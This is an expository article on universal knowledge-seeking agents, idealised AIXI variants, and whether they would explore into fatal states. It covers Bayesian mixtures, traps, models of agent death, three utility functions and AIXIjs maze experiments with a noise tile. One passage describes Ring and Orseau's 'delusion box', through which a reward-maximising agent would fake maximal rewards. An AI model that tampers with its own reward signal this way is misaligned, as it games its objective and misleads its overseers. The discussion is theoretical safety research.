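# Universal knowledge-seeking agents and the exploration of possibly fatal states

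## What are universal agents, and what is a fatal state?

A universal knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that treats every computable world as possible and values only what it learns about the one it is in. Laurent Orseau introduced the first agents of this kind in 2011 as variants of AIXI, an idealised reward-seeking agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Both kinds of agent are incomputable, so nobody can run them as written. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) presents them as models of rational behaviour in general environments, useful for studying what an ideal agent would do with unlimited computation.

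An agent that has to find out how its world works must try things, some of which it may not be able to undo. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, warns that exploration gives up reward the agent could collect now and "might lead into traps from which the agent cannot recover". An agent that wants reward explores only as a means to that end, but exploring is all that an agent that wants knowledge has to do, which raises the question of whether it would explore itself to death. Making that question precise requires specifying what the agent believes, what it maximises, and what death could mean for a mathematical object.

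### The loop of action and percept

These models divide time into steps. At step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ. The percept contains an observation and, if the agent works for reward, a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. In Leike's example, the agent is a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a built-in module.

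A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action from the history so far. An environment is a rule that gives the next percept from the history and the agent's action. Both rules may involve chance. Because both take the whole history as input, the setting is much more general than the usual one in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. Most reinforcement learning research uses Markov decision processes, in which the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to know. Here, an environment may behave one way for a million steps and differently ever after. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that the environment also never restarts, so the agent gets only one attempt.

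A deterministic environment gives a single percept probability 1 at each step, while a stochastic one spreads the probability over several. One wrong prediction therefore refutes a deterministic hypothesis, but an unlikely percept only lowers the agent's belief in a stochastic one.

### Beliefs about every computable world

The agent does not know the true environment, which the literature calls μ. It starts with a countable class of candidates (countable meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and gives each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν). Its prediction of the next percept is the weighted average of all their predictions, the Bayesian mixture:

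ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

After a percept e, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), so candidates that predicted the percept better than average gain weight and the others lose it. Suppose there are only two candidates. Pulling a lever always lights a lamp in the first, but only half the time in the second. With equal weights, the mixture gives the lamp a 3/4 probability of lighting. If it lights, the first candidate's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it stays dark, that weight falls to zero and the agent is certain of the second candidate.

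The agent is universal when its class contains every computable environment. There are only countably many of these, because each corresponds to a finite program. Bayesian learning of this sort assumes that the true environment is somewhere in the class, and Leike regards this as a weak assumption here, since current physical theories are themselves computable. The usual starting weight is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

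where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Simple worlds therefore start with more weight than complicated ones: ten extra bits of program cost a factor of about a thousand. The lengths depend on the programming language, and Leike shows that an unlucky choice of language can make a Bayesian agent misbehave badly.

A universal agent is never quite certain whether a door it has never opened leads to death. However long it has lived, its class still contains worlds that agree with everything it has seen, including some in which the door leads to death and others in which it leads somewhere harmless. The agent still gives all of these worlds some weight, so "a state that the agent believes to be fatal" can only mean one to which it assigns a very high probability of being fatal.

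### Value, horizon and AIXI

The value of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h is the reward it can expect from there on, with each future step k multiplied by a discount weight γₖ:

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × the expected sum of γₖrₖ over all steps k from t onward

Here Γₜ is the sum of the remaining discount weights. Rewards are discounted because their infinite sum might otherwise have no finite value. If the discounted sum were not divided by Γₜ, every policy's value would shrink towards zero over time, making long-run comparisons between policies meaningless.

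The discount weights set the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it looks. The horizon can be a fixed limit, after which nothing has any weight. Otherwise, theorists use an effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. With the common geometric weights, γₖ = γᵏ, the effective horizon stays the same as the agent ages. For γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps always hold 99 per cent of the remaining weight. With weights of 1/k², the horizon grows with age. At step 1,000, about half the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 steps, and at step one million, about half lies in the next million. The horizon determines how much an agent loses by dying, because the agent gives little or no weight to what it could have collected beyond it.

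AIXI is the policy that maximises V(π, ξ, h), where ξ is the mixture over the universal class under the simplicity prior. It considers each possible action, each percept that might follow, its best response to each percept, and so on up to the horizon, using the probabilities given by ξ. Its plan therefore accounts for how it could use what it learns along the way. Any policy that maximises expected reward under some mixture is called Bayes-optimal, and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the universal mixture. Aslanides and colleagues observe that knowledge-seeking agents differ from AIXI only in their utility function, which replaces reward with a measure of learning.

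### Traps

A state is the condition of the environment, which the agent may or may not be able to observe. A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it enters.

Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Under Leike's strict definition, an environment is ergodic if every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time. Leike calls an environment weakly communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second. Cohen and colleagues use "ergodic" in a looser sense, close to weakly communicating, in which a suitable policy can reach every state from every other with probability 1. Under either definition of ergodic, there is no real danger because, in their words, "every mistake can be recovered from".

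The class of all computable environments includes some in which a mistake can never be undone. Leike takes the standard example from Hutter. In one environment, action α leads to hell, with reward 0 forever, and action β leads to heaven, with reward 1 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent must choose once, without knowing which environment it is in. Any policy does badly in at least one of the two, and a policy that always picks the same action loses a full unit of reward at every step, forever, in the environment where that action leads to hell. Better learning does not help, because the agent can find out which action leads to hell only by taking one of them. In *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to these agents, Aslanides treats this difficulty as central to many of the field's negative results.

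A fatal state is a trap in which the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or in which percepts stop altogether. Some traps are not fatal, such as a one-way door into an enormous library, which might be an excellent place for a knowledge-seeker to stay forever. Heaven and hell in Hutter's example are both traps, and they are equally fatal because each gives one unchanging percept whatever the agent does. An agent indifferent to reward has no reason to prefer one over the other.

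### Three accounts of death

The most direct way to model death is as an absorbing state. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define a death-state as one from which the environment always returns the same percept with probability 1, whatever the agent does. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, but offer two simple readings: all future rewards are 0, or future percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions.

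The choice among these makes little difference for a reward-maximiser, as long as the reward after death is zero, but it matters for a knowledge-seeker. A knowledge-seeker learns nothing from an unchanging percept once it knows that the percept will never change, whereas a world that gives no reward may still contain much to learn. An agent that has lost all influence over its percepts can no longer choose what to observe, but it may go on learning if they still vary. Such paralysis counts as fatal under the definition above, but it is less bad for a knowledge-seeker than an unchanging percept.

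Martin and colleagues also give a second account, which starts from a technicality. Some programs fall silent partway through, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance and strike them from the list. The universal class therefore has to include semimeasures, environment models whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. The missing amount is the semimeasure loss:

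L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e

Martin and colleagues read L as the probability that the agent dies at this step. No percept arrives, and a policy that needs a percept before it can choose its next action has nothing to work on, so the loop halts. They then prove that the two accounts agree for agents that maximise reward. Add a special death-percept with reward 0, give it the missing probability, and let it repeat forever once it has appeared. Every policy then has the same value as before. (The zero matters, and shifting the range of rewards changes how such an agent treats death.)

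*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example of how the risk that an interaction ends lowers an action's value. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. Always choosing action 2 would have a value of 2 without the risk, but the agent receives each reward only if it has survived every round so far, so the value drops to 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

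The same two authors doubt that the death reading is correct. They know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they find it as natural to read the loss as total ignorance about what comes next. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to a red light and 0.5 to a green one. On the death reading, there is a 0.2 chance that nothing ever happens again. On the ignorance reading, some light will appear, and the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.5. A third treatment, Solomonoff normalisation, rescales the two numbers to 0.375 and 0.625, which leaves no chance of death in the model.

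This objection has force, because the loss comes from programs that stop producing output, and these have no obvious link to cliffs or fires. An argument about danger is stronger if it uses an explicit absorbing state. The death reading is also harder to apply to agents that do not seek reward, because someone has to decide what a history that stops is worth, without zero reward as a default.

In both accounts so far, the agent is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but whose mind nothing in the game can overwrite. A physical machine's program can be overwritten, so Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment read and write the agent's code.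 At each step the agent outputs an action and a proposed text for its own next program, and the environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run. On this third account, an agent dies when the environment replaces its program with one that no longer pursues its goal, such as Ring and Orseau's "simpleton", which makes the same choice forever. Percepts may keep arriving exactly as before even after the agent has died in this sense.

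Replacement is probably the closest of the three to what destruction means for a real machine. It is also the hardest to reason about, and Ring and Orseau mostly offer what they call "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) go further and let the environment compute the agent as well, so when an agent has died depends on where one draws the line between it and everything else. AIXI as usually defined cannot represent a change to its own code, even in principle. Partly for this reason, Leike considers only agents outside their environments in his thesis, and he notes that the theory of decision-making by agents inside their environments is still underdeveloped.

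### Optimal from where it stands

In a world with traps it is not obvious what it would mean for an agent to do well. One could compare its total reward with that of the best policy from the first step onward. The difference is its regret, and heaven and hell show that no agent can keep regret low in every environment. Theorists have therefore fallen back on a more modest standard, asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011. Write Vmax(μ, h) for the best value that any policy could achieve in the true environment after history h, and hₜ for the history up to step t. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its shortfall vanishes with probability 1:

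Vmax(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average shortfall has to vanish:

(1/t) × Σ [Vmax(μ, hₖ) − V(π, μ, hₖ)] → 0 as t → ∞, summed over k = 1 to t

A variation on one of Leike's examples shows the difference between the two standards. One slot machine pays 0 and another pays 1, and the agent pulls the first only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, forever. Its shortfall jumps at each of those steps, so it fails the strong standard. But the jumps become so rare that the average shortfall goes to zero, so the agent meets the weak standard on these machines.

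Both formulas compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, because Vmax takes the actual history as its input. An agent that walked into hell at step 1 therefore has a shortfall of zero from step 2 onward, since no policy could do better from inside hell. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally", and Leike concludes that the standard gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. Leike also proves that if the environment allows recovery and the discounting meets certain conditions, an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero also has an average regret per step that goes to zero. In those cases, the standard does imply good performance from the start. In general, asymptotic optimality guarantees neither good performance from the start nor survival.

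### The door

An agent might stand in a corridor it knows thoroughly, facing a door it has never opened. In some of the worlds it gives weight to, the door opens onto rooms unlike anything it has seen. In others, there is one unchanging percept behind the door, or none at all, and no way back. The agent believes the door is fatal if nearly all the weight is on the second group of worlds, and that it may be fatal if the weight is divided between the two groups. AIXI would compare the reward it expects on each side, but what would an agent do if it cared only about learning?

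## What does a knowledge-seeking agent maximise?

### An agent without a teacher

AIXI has no goal until somebody supplies its rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that this makes it less than fully autonomous, because a "teacher" outside the agent has to define its task by choosing the rewards. Orseau also objected that AIXI can converge to suboptimal behaviour because it may stop exploring too early. Orseau therefore replaced the reward with one built-in goal, which is to explore the agent's whole world as well as possible.

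*Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), the journal version, places the new agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence with a universal mixture and has no influence over the data it learns from. AIXI influences its data through its actions, which it chooses to get reward. The knowledge-seeking agent also chooses its actions, but for the sake of the data.

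*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as exploring while it expects the results to be useful and stopping once it is certain enough, unlike agents that get a bonus for novelty alone. Whether stopping is a fault depends on what one wants from the agent. Further exploration may well be a waste for an agent that wants reward, but Orseau's agent wants only knowledge, so exploring takes no time away from any other goal.

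Rewards are also easy to fake. Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets the agent change its observations before they reach it. A reward-maximiser can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent gives probability P to having such a box, and could earn an average reward of r per step without using it. Its expected reward per step is at least P if it uses the box and at most Pr + (1 − P) if it doesn't, so it will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is one half.

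A knowledge-seeker gains much less from the box. Reading observations that it wrote itself may confirm that the box exists, but the agent cannot learn from them which of the many worlds with such a box it lives in. Ring and Orseau conclude that of the four kinds of agent they compare, only the knowledge-seeker would avoid constant use of the box. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked.

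### Three utilities

We can define a knowledge-seeking agent by replacing the reward rₖ in the value formula with a utility uₖ that the agent computes from its own history. We then have to choose how to measure the knowledge a percept provides.

Ring and Orseau start with deterministic environments, each of which is either consistent with the history h or ruled out by it. The total prior weight of the consistent environments is the mixture's probability for the whole history, ξ(h). A small ξ(h) means the agent has ruled out environments with much of the prior weight, so they set u(h) = −ξ(h). They also give this agent an unusual horizon, which puts all the weight on utility at a single step a fixed distance ahead. The agent therefore aims to know as much as possible by that step, regardless of when it learns it.

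Later definitions score each percept as it arrives. Write ξ(e) for the probability that the mixture gives to percept e after the history and the chosen action, and Ent(w) for the entropy of the agent's beliefs, −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν). Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when one environment has all the weight, and log₂ N when N environments share it equally. The three utilities are:

Square-KSA: u(e) = −ξ(e)

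Shannon-KSA: u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)

KL-KSA: u(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

The names come from what the agents expect to get. Averaging −ξ(e) over the percepts, each with its own probability ξ(e), gives −Σ ξ(e)², a sum of squares. Averaging −log₂ ξ(e) gives −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e), which is the entropy that Claude Shannon defined in 1948, here applied to the next percept. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

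KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The short derivation below shows how it relates to the drop in entropy.

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA both assign higher utility to percepts they considered less likely, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as an intrinsic desire for surprise. They differ in how they value rare percepts. Square-KSA assigns −0.001 to a one-in-a-thousand percept and −0.000001 to a one-in-a-million percept, which are almost the same. Shannon-KSA assigns about 10 bits to the first and 20 to the second, and its utility has no upper limit. The opposite of both is Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for each percept it predicts correctly, so an unchanging percept would be ideal for it.

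KL-KSA's utility is instead the uncertainty about its environment that a percept removes. Papers define this information gain either as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs or as the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones, KL(w(·|e)‖w). *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) both use the divergence, and the latter traces knowledge-seeking agents back to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995. For a single percept, the two measures can even differ in sign. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of one of two environments, and then a percept leaves it evenly divided. Its entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1, so its information gain is −0.531 bits by the entropy measure but 0.737 bits by the divergence measure. The choice does not affect the agent's plans, because the two measures have the same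 average over the percepts the agent expects.

### From beliefs to predictions

The expected information gain of an action equals a simpler quantity that depends only on what each environment predicts, so computing it does not require the entropy of beliefs that the agent does not hold yet.

Write out the two entropies and average over percepts:

Expected gain = Σₑ ξ(e) Σ w(ν|e) log₂ w(ν|e) − Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

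Bayes' rule gives w(ν|e) = w(ν)ν(e)/ξ(e). One can therefore replace ξ(e)w(ν|e) with w(ν)ν(e) in the left-hand term. In the right-hand term, one can insert Σₑ ν(e), because it equals 1. Both terms then have the same weights, and they combine:

Expected gain = Σ w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [w(ν|e)/w(ν)]

Bayes' rule also says that w(ν|e)/w(ν) is the same as ν(e)/ξ(e). Substituting this gives the identity:

Expected gain = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ)

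An action is informative to the extent that the candidate environments' predictions of what will happen next differ from their average. If the predictions are all the same, every divergence is zero and the agent expects to learn nothing, however odd the percept is.

The lever and lamp from the first section illustrate the identity. The lamp lights with probability 3/4, which brings a gain of only 0.082 bits, and stays dark with probability 1/4, which reveals the true world and brings 1 bit. The expected gain is 0.311 bits. The divergences of the two worlds from the mixture are 0.415 and 0.208 bits, and their average is also 0.311.

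Splitting the logarithm in the identity gives a third form:

Expected gain = Ent(ξ) − Σ w(ν) Ent(ν)

Here Ent(ξ) is the entropy of the agent's prediction, which Shannon-KSA maximises. The other term is the average randomness within the environments. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the entropy of the mixture comes from both uncertainty about which environment is true and noise in the environments. A deterministic environment has no noise, so Ent(ν) is zero for every ν in a deterministic class, and Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA agree on the expected value of every action. The algebra also works with a whole string of percepts in place of e, so they agree on the expected value of every plan too. They disagree about the lamp because 0.5 of the 0.811 bits in Ent(ξ) is noise.

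### Four possible worlds

An example, worked out here from the definitions, illustrates what the agents look for. There are four possible worlds, all deterministic and equally likely. Each action divides them into groups of worlds that return the same percept. An action that splits them 2/2 always eliminates two worlds. An action that splits them 3/1 has a 1/4 chance of leaving one world and a 3/4 chance of leaving three.

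| Split of the four worlds | Probabilities of the percepts | Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA (bits) | Square-KSA, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/1 | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.375 |
| 2/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2/1/1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| 1/1/1/1 | 1/4 each | 2 | 0.75 |

The last column adds 1 to each of Square-KSA's scores so that an action from which the agent learns nothing scores zero. As long as percepts never stop, this shift does not change the ranking of plans.

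For the 3/1 split, the expected gain is the average drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which starts at 2 bits. If three worlds survive, the entropy falls to 1.585 bits, a gain of 0.415. If one survives, it falls to zero, a gain of 2. The expected gain is therefore 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. All three agents prefer the even split to the 3/1 split, just as a good player of Twenty Questions asks a question that divides the candidates in half.

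These agents do not always choose the same action. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, and one action's outcomes split them 4/4 while another's split them 6/1/1. Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA score the even split at 1 bit and the uneven one at 1.061 bits, because each of the two rare outcomes would identify the true world and yield 3 bits. Square-KSA (again with 1 added) scores them 0.5 and 0.406, so it would choose the even split.

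The agents also differ over plans with several steps. Suppose one plan separates all four worlds in a single step, while another halves them and then halves the remainder. Without discounting, Shannon-KSA is indifferent, since both plans bring 2 bits. Logarithms turn the product of probabilities along a history into a sum, so the total does not depend on how the learning is split into steps. Squares lack this property. Summed step by step, Square-KSA's scores are 0.75 for the single step and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the two halvings, so it prefers to learn the same thing more slowly. Ring and Orseau's version avoids this preference because it counts only what the agent knows at one future date, and by then both plans have ruled out all but the same world.

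These sums assume that every environment always returns some percept. An environment modelled as a semimeasure may end instead, and this can lead an entropy-seeking agent to choose the wrong action. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two equally likely environments and two actions. After action α, the first environment returns percept 0 with probability 0.1, and the second returns percept 1 with probability 0.1. After action β, both return percept 0 with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the environment ends. The agent can tell the two environments apart only by taking α, but the entropy formula gives α a score of 0.432 and β a score of 0.5, so the agent picks β and learns nothing.

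Leike and Hutter solve this by rescaling the mixture with Solomonoff normalisation. The two percepts after α then each have probability 1/2, so together they are worth 1 bit, and the single percept after β is worth nothing. The agent now picks the informative action. It also ignores that α ends the environment nine times out of ten and β only half the time, because normalisation removes that difference. Such an agent can take account of death only if some environment represents it explicitly, for example as an unchanging percept.

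### How much is there to learn?

KL-KSA's utility has a natural ceiling. Its gain at each step is the entropy before the percept minus the entropy after it, so in the sum over many steps everything cancels except the beginning and the end:

Total gain = Ent(w) − Ent(w | h)

Entropy is never negative, so the total cannot exceed Ent(w), the entropy of the prior. In the four-world example there are 2 bits to learn, and an agent that has learned them can gain no more information. With a million equally likely worlds, there are about 20 bits to learn. Lattimore proved in *Theory of general reinforcement learning* that if the prior has finite entropy, the information-seeking value stays finite over an endless lifetime, even without discounting.

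The universal prior does not satisfy this condition. Its weights are 2^(−K(ν)), so −log₂ w(ν) is simply K(ν), and the entropy is the average length of the shortest programs:

Ent(w) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) K(ν)

This sum is infinite, even if it includes only the worlds in which a light flashes once, at step n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program for the nth world has to specify n, which takes roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant. The world's weight is therefore at least some constant times 1/(n (log₂ n)²). Its program length is about log₂ n for a typical large n, so weight times length is of the order of 1/(n log₂ n). These terms add up to infinity, but very slowly. The worlds between a thousand and a million contribute about as much as those between a million and a trillion, or those between a trillion and a trillion trillion.

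(The weights 2^(−K) add up to less than 1, but dividing by their sum would not make an infinite total finite.)

No single deterministic world contains an infinite amount of information, though. If the true environment μ is deterministic, it gives probability 1 to what actually happens, so the mixture must give it at least w(μ), and

−log₂ ξ(h) ≤ −log₂ w(μ) = K(μ)

However long Shannon-KSA lives, its total surprise never exceeds the length of the shortest program for its world. Ring and Orseau mean this when they write that the agent, with this prior, tries to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows about the environment. The agent does not know which world it is in, so it has to average over all of them, and that average is infinite. The St Petersburg game has the same structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss, so the average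 prize is infinite even though every possible prize is finite.

An agent cannot rank two plans that both have infinite expected value, even if it would learn far more from one of them in the next hour. A universal knowledge-seeker therefore needs either discounting or a finite horizon to keep the value finite. Either is enough if the set of percepts is finite, because a percept from a set of N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits on average. With 256 possible percepts, a lifetime of 1,000 steps has a value of at most 8,000 bits. An endless lifetime with discount weights of 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on has a value of at most 800 bits.

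Leike and Hutter have the agent count information only up to a last step m, which may depend on the present step. They prove that with this restriction, policies as close to optimal as one likes are limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has done so. Exactly optimal policies may be harder to compute.

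Discounting, the other remedy, makes the agent prefer to gain information sooner. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plan that separates four worlds in one step is worth 2 bits and the plan that takes two steps is worth 1.9 bits, so Shannon-KSA is no longer indifferent between them.

### What the agents provably learn

Orseau proved that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. According to Leike and Hutter, the result covers all deterministic computable environments and holds for both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent. Strong asymptotic optimality is defined as in the first section, but with the best attainable utility in place of the best attainable reward.

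An agent that already knew the true environment would seem to have nothing to learn, so "best" needs a definition. Ring and Orseau's benchmark agent predicts percepts with the true environment but scores them by the learner's prior beliefs. It resembles an expert who knows the answer and picks the experiments that will most quickly convince a novice. Suppose the true world is the fourth of four, and the agent can choose between an action that splits the worlds two and two and an action that separates the fourth from the rest. The learner picks the even split, which it expects to bring 1 bit instead of 0.811. The benchmark agent picks the uneven split because it knows this will eliminate three worlds and bring 2 bits. Orseau's theorem implies that the learner's disadvantage eventually vanishes.

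Convergence of value concerns utility and leaves open whether the agent ends up knowing its world. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) answer this question for KL-KSA, an agent they designed for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. They also show that it does not mistake noise for information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

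That last result is stronger than what ordinary Bayesian learning provides. Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent with Solomonoff's prior learns the value of its own policy, because it keeps seeing the results of that policy. In general it does not learn what would happen if it acted differently. For example, an agent that always turns left may learn to predict the results of turning left but still be completely wrong about what happens when it turns right.

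When the prior has finite entropy, the identity from earlier in this section suggests why KL-KSA does better. The total information it can expect to collect is finite, and it always follows the plan that promises the most. The amount promised by the best remaining plan must therefore shrink to zero, since otherwise the agent would go on collecting it and exceed the total. Now take any other plan π. Its expected gain is a weighted sum of divergences, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as the single term for the true environment:

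w(μ | h) × KL(μ‖ξ), for the percepts that would follow under π

The value of the best plan is at least that of π, so this term must also go to zero. With probability 1, the weight w(μ | h) that the agent gives the true environment stays above some positive level, so the divergence must go to zero. The agent's predictions for π therefore approach the true ones, whether or not it ever carries out π.

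The agent may still not identify the true environment, because two worlds that no course of action can tell apart may both keep their weight forever. The argument also takes the agent's history as given, so it covers only the actions still open to the agent. For example, someone who goes through one of two doors, which then locks behind them, can learn everything about the room and still not know what was behind the other door.

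## What changes when the world is random?

Shannon-KSA makes the same plans as KL-KSA as long as every world it considers is deterministic. In a random world, an agent can know the rules completely and still be unable to predict what it will see next. At that point KL-KSA has nothing left to learn, but Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA keep getting utility from percepts that teach them nothing.

### The coin and the lamp

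Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is fair. Every environment it gives weight to predicts heads with probability 1/2, and so does the mixture. Each toss is then worth −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit to Shannon-KSA and 0.5 to Square-KSA (adding 1 to its scores, as before). Each toss is worth nothing to KL-KSA because all the environments make the same prediction. These values don't change with repetition, so the millionth toss is still worth 1 bit to Shannon-KSA.

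The lamp from the first section, which may or may not be random, shows how the agents differ. The first pull of the lever is worth 0.811 bits to Shannon-KSA and 0.311 to KL-KSA. If the lamp lights ten times running, the next pull is worth only about 0.005 bits to KL-KSA. If it ever stays dark, the agent knows that the lamp is random. The lever is then worth nothing to KL-KSA, but its value to Shannon-KSA rises to 1 bit per pull, even though there is nothing left to learn.

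Shannon-KSA would still prefer an experiment with four equally likely results, which is worth 2 bits, to flipping a fair coin, which is worth 1 bit. But no experiment with two possible results is worth more than 1 bit, so an agent that can flip a coin never has a reason to prefer such an experiment. The 3/1 split of four worlds, for example, is worth only 0.811 bits, so the agent would always flip the coin instead.

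The more random a noise source is, the more informative experiments an entropy-seeking agent will pass up for it. If there are 256 possible percepts, a source that produces each with equal probability is worth 8 bits per step, the maximum for any action. Equal probabilities also give Square-KSA its highest possible score. An entropy-seeker that has found such a source can therefore never do better by leaving, even if an experiment elsewhere would resolve all its uncertainty about its world. Aslanides compares the source to a detuned television.

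KL-KSA's immunity to noise depends on whether the noise is random within each world it considers. Suppose one agent considers a single world in which a fair coin is tossed twice, and another considers four equally likely deterministic worlds, one for each possible sequence of heads and tails. The two agents make identical predictions, but KL-KSA expects no information from the tosses in the first case and 2 bits in the second, because each toss rules out half of the remaining deterministic worlds. Shannon-KSA expects 2 bits in both cases, since its utility depends only on the predictions.

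Leike also describes the universal mixture both ways, as an average over random environments and, equivalently, as a sum over programs that each compute a definite response to the agent's actions. KL-KSA ignores static only if its hypotheses include "this is static" as a single world. If it must treat every possible run of static as a separate world, it will watch the television too.

### The noise tile

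Aslanides built the television into AIXIjs, a program that runs approximate versions of these agents in small mazes. The maze is a ten-by-ten grid. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stands still, and it observes only which adjacent tiles are walls and what reward it receives. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a large reward with probability 0.75 at each step.

For the noise experiment, Aslanides added a tile next to the agent's starting position that produces uniformly random percepts. There are so many possible percepts that each one is less likely than anything the agent expects to meet by exploring. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stayed with the noise and stopped exploring. KL-KSA explored the maze as usual, because watching the tile could not change its beliefs.

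Since Aslanides designed the tile to defeat entropy-seekers, this result mostly confirms what the definitions already imply. A second experiment is less contrived, because its only source of randomness is the dispenser. The agents ran with two models of the maze. In the simpler one, the agent knows the layout but not the dispenser's location. In the richer one, it is uncertain about each tile separately. The scores are the percentage of reachable tiles the agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with one standard deviation.

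| Agent | Only the dispenser's place unknown | Every tile uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.93 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

With the simpler model, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn about its world. The dispenser is then the only thing it cannot predict, worth 0.811 bits per step to Shannon-KSA by the definitions, and both entropy-seekers stay on it. KL-KSA no longer prefers any action and chooses at random. Aslanides attributes at least part of its higher score to this random movement, so its 11-point lead is weak evidence of better exploration. The richer model allows a fairer comparison. An agent that finds one dispenser there learns nothing about the other tiles, so KL-KSA still has reason to visit them, and it covered more than 90 per cent of the maze within 100 steps.

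The planner is probably responsible for the 14-point gap between Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA. AIXIjs cannot compute the best plan exactly, so it simulates a limited number of possible futures, typically 600 per decision, and concentrates on those that look promising. To judge which look promising, it scales each estimated value by the range of utilities the agent could receive. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to choose one, and set it at 1,000 bits per percept. Ordinary percepts are worth only a few bits, so good and bad plans have almost the same value after scaling. Aslanides names this as a likely cause of Shannon-KSA's poor performance.

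The planner also looks only six steps ahead. The agents discount by 0.99 per step, so those six steps hold less than 6 per cent of the weight that the ideal agent would consider. Aslanides and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the agents short-sighted and their behaviour erratic. The agents cannot take into account that a move now will lose them a hundred steps of learning later. The experiments are therefore decent evidence about what attracts each agent, but poor evidence about how an ideal agent would treat a risk to its whole future.

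### Is it safe to stare at noise?

An entropy-seeker's safety depends only on where the noise is. If it starts beside a harmless and sufficiently rich source of noise, it will stay there for good, so fatal states elsewhere cannot hurt it.

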